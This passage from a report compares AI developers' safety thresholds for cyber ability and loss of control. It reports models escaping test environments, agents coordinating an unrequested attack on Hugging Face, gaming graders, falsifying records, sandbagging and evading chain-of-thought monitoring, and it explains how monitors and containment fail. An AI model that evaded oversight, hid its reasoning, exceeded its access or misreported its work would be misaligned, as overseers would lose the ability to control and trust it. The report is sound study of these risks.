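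The threshold gives no number for "many", and whether a model meets it depends heavily on how a "reasonably hardened" target differs from a hardened one. When OpenAI later applied the threshold to a model, it summarised the first clause as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This summary is slightly looser than the original because it omits the word "critical" and seems to allow some human involvement.

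Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, while OpenAI has two. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Because this definition depends on consequences, the company has to estimate who would use the model and how well their targets would withstand attacks. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, which an experiment could in principle determine.

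Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its October 2024 policy listed cyber operations among the abilities the company would investigate, and suggested that advanced cyber abilities might call for tiered access or a phased release. But the policy did not specify a level of ability that would require either measure.

### The first High rating and Project Glasswing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on February 5, 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding tool, was the company's first model to be rated High for cyber ability, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The model's release later drew a legal complaint. OpenAI also began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security workers more help than ordinary users get. On March 5 it released GPT-5.4, which AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System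 Card* describes as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Its policy did not require this. Acting on its own judgment lets a company respond to dangers that nobody wrote down in advance, which is useful in a fast-moving field. But outsiders have no rule against which to check the decision, and the company can reverse it without breaking a promise.

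About two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic still handles the danger with filters for the public and vetting for Mythos users instead of a threshold.

### "Cannot rule out" Critical

OpenAI faced the same question under its framework four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model called Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The post gave no scores but stated that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

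Although OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it still added safeguards. Its framework calls for additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that the company expects to reach it. OpenAI tightened its network and tool restrictions, encrypted the model's weights and guarded them more closely, and moved tests into isolated environments. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with automated systems that read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to risky behaviour. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

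In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical threshold. Astra came before that update, so OpenAI had to work out what Critical safeguards should be while it was already developing a model that might need them.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Anthropic had kept its Mythos-class ability from the public for about two months, although it had no threshold. These dates are weak evidence of which company was more careful, since they also depend on how quickly each could build filters that it trusted.

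### What Astra could do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the fullest evidence. OpenAI ran some of the tests, and Irregular, an outside security company, ran others.

| Test | Run by | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how programs function without their source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
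| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break software similar to that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Complete long attack scenarios, at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Sol's ExploitBench score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Astra's perfect score on the same test is less impressive than it looks, because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

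OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. There Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, a figure that appears in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The two scores aren't directly comparable, since ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a 31.5% success rate would give this chance of at least one success in five:

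1 − (1 − 0.315)⁵ ≈ 0.85

Some flaws are much harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. But an attacker can usually try again, so single-attempt scores understate what a patient attacker could do. While working on these newer flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days without being asked to look for them.

The expert-led tests are the most directly relevant to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security staff had up to 64 copies of Astra work together on widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. The staff supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found new flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that the test copy of the browser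 lacked some of the public release's protections, they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with a Critical rating. Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. One would have let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's team may have given the model more time and run more copies of it. The threshold also requires "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. A strict reader could have argued for keeping Astra at High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which is the right way to err when the model is already breaking into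 software that billions of people might use.

### Safeguards at release

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three disasters: a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system, disruption of power plants or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It considered that Astra might contribute to them either by following a malicious user's directions or by taking a harmful action that nobody had requested.

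OpenAI first relied on training Astra to refuse malicious users. Without other safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in a set of adversarial tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the conversation and the model's internal activity, and set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and tried to block the ones it found. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Astra also went through a voluntary White House review, after which officials asked for no changes to its safeguards.

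The monitor for unrequested actions reads Astra's reasoning and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so Astra could do harm before the monitor stops it, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor on one of its older programming interfaces because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

Vetted defenders get a less restricted version of Astra through Daybreak, OpenAI's newer name for its trusted access programme. The ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the programme's main tier for defensive work, Astra completed 92%. Blue leaves most restrictions in place, though, and its users got full answers to just 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

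### A lighter model catches up

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in November and rated both Critical. The new Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the flaws disclosed between June and August, and Sol in 50.5%, Infobae reports. Sol costs developers a quarter as much as Astra for the same amount of text. OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-6 Sol only High in September. A model meant for everyday work therefore reached Critical less than three months after OpenAI's most expensive model did.

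Outside testers disagreed about how far the new Astra had advanced. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed it at the frontier for cyber ability, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Infobae adds that Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Mowshowitz judged the model moderately more capable and suggested that OpenAI might need a level above Critical. A higher level could be useful because once every new flagship is rated Critical, the company can't use the rating to identify models that need further precautions.

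OpenAI limited the new models more tightly than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, because they had resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. It adjusted what they would refuse and planned to offer reduced refusals only to a smaller group approved for a separate tier, Daybreak Red. The company conceded that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI had changed its safeguards since September without changing its rating, which suggests that it now cares as much about how reliably a model refuses as about the threshold itself.

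### How the danger differs from the biological one

A detailed plan for making a pathogen does little to help anyone stop it. Defenders might learn which precursor to control, but a vaccine takes months or years. A software company can learn from a working exploit exactly what to repair, and an update can protect everyone who installs it. Blocking vaccine researchers or security engineers delays benefits, but blocking the engineers may also leave existing vulnerabilities open. This is why Anthropic could leave most biology research blocked in Fable for months while both companies rushed to get cyber abilities to selected users.

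Harm from a cyberattack also tends to become apparent sooner. Ransomware victims receive a ransom demand, and a crashed payment system is obvious within minutes, although spies can stay hidden in a network for years. Attacks are also common, so developers can learn from real misuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that criminals already use AI to improve phishing, write malicious software faster and avoid detection, and that they don't need the best models to do it. A developer that set its cyber threshold too high would probably find out through a run of damaging but survivable attacks, whereas it might discover the same mistake in a biological threshold through a pandemic. The worst cyber scenarios, such as an attack on a power grid, would not allow such gradual correction.

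The third difference is that a developer's own cyber tests can cause harm outside the test. A model that answers questions about viruses can't infect anyone during a test, but a cyber test gives a model hacking tools, a target and an instruction to break in, and a capable model may escape the test environment. OpenAI agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Astra was not involved, but according to Yeni Şafak, an experimental version of it gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure in internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also reached real organisations' systems during evaluations.

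Safeguards that begin at release come too late for this danger. OpenAI now halts a process that triggers a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to eWeek, its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The company also uses decoys to test whether a model stays within bounds. In tests based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it placed a tempting but unauthorised target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into it in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

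A clean result in a decoy test is encouraging, but the model may have recognised the test. Outside testers can also have trouble seeing a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to monitor Astra during the institute's cyber tests using summaries of the model's reasoning, but found that up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

### Defenders first

Attackers and defenders want the same tool, so developers commonly give it to defenders first. This is meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get something equally capable. Project Glasswing and Daybreak both take this approach, but the companies behind them disagreed about how many defenders to include.

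In April 2026, the month of Anthropic's restricted release, OpenAI argued for giving a large group access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Its action plan criticised limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. OpenAI argued that these abilities will almost certainly spread around the world as techniques leak, competitors adapt and open models improve, so restricting a model delays attackers without stopping them. It wants to turn the leading companies' temporary advantage into lasting protection by getting the tools to as many trusted defenders as possible. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities run vulnerable systems, and OpenAI proposed to reach the smaller ones through security firms because they lack the staff to use such models directly. Users who wanted more powerful help would face stricter vetting and monitoring.

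Limiting access to a small group also has advantages. A few organisations maintain the browsers, operating systems and cloud services that everyone else depends on, so a repair by one of them can protect millions of people outside the programme. Each additional participant adds less protection and gives attackers another account to steal. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted users, and the company requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

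The best evidence that defenders benefit comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI announced on November 5 and rated Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model suggested repairs, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws. In a laboratory test by Dragos, an industrial security firm, a model working on a mock power plant found two zero-days in software that manages the plant's protective equipment. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest of that tier.

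The Firefox result also exposes a weakness in the argument. Earlier AI models had already helped Mozilla harden the browser, yet GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws that those models had missed. An attacker with an equally capable model would be looking for flaws that Mozilla's earlier work did not remove. If each generation finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders need a new head start with every model, long enough to finish the repairs.

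Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Mozilla can send an update to its users quickly, but the owner of an old industrial controller may have no supplier left to write one. OpenAI's plan lists ageing systems and inconsistent patching among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published fix, and the ExploitBench scores show how good the models have become at turning known flaws into working exploits. Faster discovery could leave slow organisations worse off, at least for a while, if it makes more flaws public than they can repair.

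The value of a head start for defenders depends on how long it lasts. If attackers are a year behind, a restricted release gives defenders a year to make repairs, and there is little reason to hurry the wider release. If attackers are only weeks behind, restriction achieves little, but defenders have hardly any time to use their access. OpenAI's case for broad access depends on a gap somewhere between the two, but OpenAI gives no estimate of it in its action plan. The company also affects the length of the gap, because it sells increasingly capable models at falling prices and its competitors have to keep up.

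By November OpenAI had moved closer to the approach it criticised in April. It limited GPT-6 Cyber and the least restricted versions of GPT-6.2 to small groups of approved customers, though it still planned to widen access later. OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree less about whether to start with a few defenders and more about how soon to give other defenders access.

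## Loss of control

The thresholds for biology and hacking are mostly about people misusing a model, so a developer can lower the danger by vetting users and refusing requests. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, and the harm could begin inside the company that built the model, before anyone outside has used it.

The loss-of-control threshold is the hardest to define because the danger depends on what a model tends to do, which developers call its "propensity", as well as on what it can do. Two models with identical abilities may be very unequally dangerous. With biological weapons, by contrast, a developer can assume that some users will have bad intentions and concentrate on what the model would let them do.

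Ability and tendency also need different evidence. One success proves an ability, but a tendency is a rate, and it takes a great many tests to show that a rate is close to zero. Suppose a model behaves well in all of n independent tests. The highest rate of misbehaviour p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving might still misbehave in up to 0.3% of runs, which would be 3,000 times in a million runs. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the model can't distinguish between them.

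### What the frameworks measure instead

Developers' frameworks describe four narrower conditions that would make loss of control possible: an AI acting and spreading without human direction, deceiving its overseers, having the opportunity for serious sabotage, and automating AI research. No developer has a single test for loss of control as a whole.

OpenAI covers independent action in two of its research categories, which are areas it studies but has not set a High or Critical level for. "Long-range Autonomy" means carrying out a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" means that a model could keep itself running, copy itself, "resist shutdown", gather what it needs "to maintain and scale its own operations", and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. This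 category applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative. The definition excludes anything that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by breaking into other people's servers would count as a cyber danger instead. This exclusion is odd, because a model without money would probably have to steal its computing power.

Google DeepMind has the most developed wording on deception. Its tracked level combines "situational awareness", the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which the model runs, with "stealth", the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model can therefore cross the threshold when the developer is merely unsure whether it could do this, which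 is sensible because a model might hide the ability. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the level as vague and finds it unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it.

The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", for illustration only. Level 1 was almost identical in wording to the present tracked level. As a safeguard, Google DeepMind suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Level 2 covered a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its output. Google DeepMind suggested no safeguard for Level 2 and wrote that it was researching the problem. The April 2026 version kept Level 1, attached a risk assessment to it, and dropped Level 2.

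Under OpenAI's legal framework, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". It must also outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and be able to work alone for long periods. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

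Two other OpenAI research categories explicitly cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. "Sandbagging" is the "ability and propensity" to perform differently in safety tests than under real conditions, usually by doing worse on purpose. "Undermining Safeguards" is the "ability and propensity" to act against the safeguards placed on the model, for example by colluding with a model meant to supervise it. If OpenAI finds such an ability or propensity in a model rated High or Critical for any capability, its case that the safeguards are sufficient has to hold up despite that finding.

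Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is unusual because much of it concerns the company's own behaviour. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

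A company could cross the sabotage threshold without changing the model, by giving it more passwords and checking its work less, and could get back below it by taking the access away. No comparable step would bring a model back below a biological threshold. Once a model is past the sabotage threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen. While the risk is only just plausible, the argument can rely mainly on what the model can't do. Later it would need evidence about the model's tendencies, internal monitoring, and restrictions on what any one AI system can reach.

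### Automating AI research

A model that speeds up research may be entirely obedient, but OpenAI and Google give reasons to consider it under loss of control. OpenAI's reason is that new abilities could arrive faster than people can find and fix the dangers they bring, including dangers to human control of the system itself. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives Google's reason. A model this capable might take actions nobody directed, and the company would probably have built it into the process of developing and deploying AI, which would give it opportunities to do so.

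| Developer and level | What the model must do | Compared with | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025, lower level | Fully automate entry-level AI research | A junior researcher's work | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, March 2025, upper level | Dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | Earlier scaling | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, July 2026, single level | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or plausibly cause AI progress to double in speed | Expected progress and the fastest sustained progress without much AI help | Strong argument for safety; much stronger security, logging and outside review |
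| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time for a new generation of model to one fifth for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates | Security level 3, plus a case for safety |
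| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost | Human teams | Security level 4, plus a case for safety |

Anthropic made the largest change. A model could reach a threshold in its 2025 policy by automating the work of one kind of junior employee. The current policy requires a model to be able to replace the whole research staff, unless progress has already accelerated dramatically. In May 2025 Anthropic explained that the lower threshold was mainly about AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, a risk that now has its own threshold. But the threshold it removed was easier to check, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or more measurable thresholds "may be sensible to add".

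Google DeepMind's automation level could be lower or higher than Anthropic's, depending on what "any team" means. If it means at least one team, a model that could do the work of a small group with a narrow job would qualify. If it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's but has a stricter cost test.

OpenAI's Critical level has a leading indicator, a superhuman scientist, and a lagging indicator, progress that is five times as fast for several months. The lagging indicator is easier to observe, but by the time it was met, OpenAI would already have spent those months developing models under safeguards meant for slower progress.

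Outside review at Anthropic also depends on the research threshold. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on whether its safeguards are good enough. These reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An independent reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Below the threshold, review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it.

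### What faster progress means in months

Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one year. At that speed, a model generation that used to take eight months would take four.

The policy illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that, in an ordinary year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and improve their algorithms enough to get 3 times as much out of it. Their effective scale grows by

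3 × 3 = 9 times

Growth of this kind compounds, so at ninefold growth a year, two ordinary years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold would bring that 81-fold growth within twelve months, not the 18-fold growth that doubling the yearly figure might suggest.

The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic warns against confusing faster progress with more productive researchers. AI can write code in minutes, but it can't build a data centre in minutes. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

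81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

The researchers would have to make three years of algorithmic progress in one year to double the overall pace. If AI only doubled the speed of algorithmic work, the year's growth would be 3 × 9 = 27 times, or one and a half years of progress at the normal rate.

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is much greater. A year of progress at the 2024 rate would take 2.4 months. The framework gives the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and suggests that it might shrink to "just 4 weeks", which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. At that speed, a safety team that needs six weeks to test a model would still be testing it when the next one was ready.

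Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". This means a model can't fall just short of a numerical cutoff, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its assessors have applied the threshold consistently.

Anthropic has revised its research threshold twice since introducing the current policy in February 2026, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addresses a case in which a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold through acceleration, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement and the trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway increase. A company could therefore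 come to depend on AI for half its progress without reaching the threshold.

### How much of the research AI does

Developers measure a model's ability to speed up AI research partly by tracking their own progress. Google DeepMind's record of its progress is useful evidence because it doesn't expect any outsider to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. When it tests for biological or cyber uplift, by contrast, it has to worry that outsiders will put more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. Anthropic has also surveyed its research staff.

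The share of a company's work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the company is moving. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, a project would take half as long. To make the project five times as fast, AI would have to cut the total time, including the wait for experiments to finish, by four fifths. A laboratory could therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still be well below OpenAI's Critical level.

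Much of the public evidence is about how developers use their own models. ynet's Hebrew report *Google unveils a new AI model, but is in no hurry to release it to the public* states that thousands of Google employees already work with Gemini 4 Argon on software, research and writing. In one experiment, the model helped researchers improve a quantum-computing algorithm by 40% within minutes. That is an impressive result on one problem, but it doesn't show how quickly Google is producing better models. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of "rapid progress in our internal research" and expected models to be doing most of its security work soon. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution", and OpenAI has since quoted him in setting out its policy aims.

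The newest ratings are more about hacking than loss of control. OpenAI's first Critical ratings were for cyber ability, which is relevant to loss of control mainly because of the risk that a model escapes. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds, but Mowshowitz did not think the model called for major alarm.

Argon also shows how a model's tendencies can make a test of its abilities unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that it was much more aware of being tested than Google's earlier models. In one passage of its reasoning, it predicted that hijacking a compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper, and concluded that it must not do so. The conclusion was right, but the reasoning doesn't show that Argon would behave the same way if it didn't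 expect to appear in a paper. Even the biological part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Google relies partly on monitoring Argon's chain of thought, which is readable by default. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has an incentive to, but then performs worse on hard tasks. Serious sabotage is presumably a hard task, so monitoring should still be useful. Evading monitoring is part of the ability that Google DeepMind's abandoned Level 2 described.

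Developers can accidentally weaken the safeguard of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

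### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence about tendencies came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were copies of several models working through tasks on their own. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate, and over several days a large group of them attacked Hugging Face.

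Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

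The AIs were trying to get a passing score, not to rebel. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), they developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had reached their answers, and spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had not implemented. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, with little interest in stealing the answers.

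The agents' behaviour is more worrying than their motive. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. One acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some risked their own scores on experiments so that the others could learn from the results. The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, to hide it from an imaginary examiner. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

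METR's account has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable. They accepted no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to its models and knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The broad numbers should still be sound because they come from a large record of the messages themselves, but conclusions about what the agents under investigation were trying to do deserve more caution.

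Under OpenAI's threshold system, GPT-5.6's High cyber rating already called for safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal deployment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026) reports that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented those safeguards.

The wording was open to dispute, because an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents is large, but OpenAI might not have considered it a deployment. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.

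The incident also exposed a weakness in how the framework triggers these safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that among the three main categories, only a High cyber rating called for safeguards against misalignment, and then only "probably". A High rating for self-improvement calls for only tighter security. A model that was poor at hacking but trusted with much of the company's research might therefore never trigger the safeguards designed for untrustworthy models.

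Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July 2026. In September it revealed another, in which an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems during testing. ynet reports that the break-in happened in January but that Anthropic found it only in August, despite having already conducted a review. The report contains no evidence that Claude hid the break-in. Even without deception by the model, a developer can miss such an incident for seven months because there is too much activity to read.

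OpenAI has had trouble stopping agents even when it detects a problem. The same ynet report, which draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, describes dozens of cases under investigation at the company. In one, the monitoring system flagged within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept going for more than two hours. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this.

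### A judgement made in February

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

By that definition, the judgement still holds. Activity on the message board wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. METR's account doesn't describe agents trying to keep themselves running or seize power, and the two-hour failure at OpenAI was a delay in stopping one agent. None of these cases shows a model that could have withstood a determined effort to shut it down.

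But the definition is strict, and readers could easily have taken the judgement to mean that models could not yet escape their developers' control at all. The Claude incident had already happened when the report came out, though nobody knew about it. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user", and the July agents did that for days. They also carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, which fits the wording of Long-range Autonomy very closely. The February judgement was about what the models of the time could do, and stronger ones have since appeared. It should now be read as a statement about permanent loss of control, because temporary loss of control has happened several times.

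### The case against a capability threshold

These incidents support the argument that a threshold for loss of control should not be based on capability alone. In OpenAI's decoy tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often went after the unauthorised target, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. A capability threshold would rank Astra as the more dangerous of the two, even though Sol poses the greater risk if the decoy tests are a fair guide.

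Capability thresholds also describe what a model can do, whereas the July attack was carried out by many agents working together. By sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, they reached milestones that METR believes they could not have reached alone. An evaluation that gives one copy of a model one task would miss this. Even a careful test of the finished model would miss the problem if it began during training. Google DeepMind requires its full capability assessment only before a new model's first external deployment. However, it also monitors models during development and requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a research or stealth level.

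Capability tests are also unreliable if the model doesn't try its best. Developers can safely assume that it does when it has no reason to do badly, but the models that pose the greatest risk of loss of control also have the most reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

A model's abilities are steadier than its tendencies, which can change with a new round of training, an unusual prompt or an impossible task, as the July agents showed. If a model can't keep a plan hidden or work out where it is running, its tendencies hardly matter, because people will catch it. Testers can therefore give it stealth and awareness tasks. If it fails them after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities, they have a case for safety that doesn't depend on its tendencies. Astra's decoy results can't support such a case, because Astra may have recognised the decoys.

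The newer frameworks give some weight to both ability and tendency. Google DeepMind uses a model's abilities to decide when it needs an assessment, then considers its tendencies in the result. A model past the stealth level can pass if it is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Under Anthropic's sabotage threshold, a developer can similarly rely first on the model's limitations, then on evidence about its behaviour as those limitations disappear.

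A capability threshold is a good way to decide when to start worrying about loss of control. It is much less help in deciding when to stop worrying, because every leading model will eventually pass it. The decision then depends on evidence about models' tendencies, which is the weakest evidence developers have. Anthropic's policy anticipates an even worse position at the research threshold, where AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety assessment and could be manipulating it. The company wants very high standards of evidence at that point, and plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

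Incidents could be a better trigger than either kind of test. A break-in that nobody requested is direct evidence of both ability and tendency, and a developer could promise in advance to treat one as seriously as a failed evaluation. OpenAI's category for undermined safeguards comes close to this, because it requires a response to whatever ability or tendency the company discovers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to go further and establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it paused some of its work while it tightened its controls. It has not yet published a threshold for how much misbehaviour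 it would accept.

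## Emotional dependence

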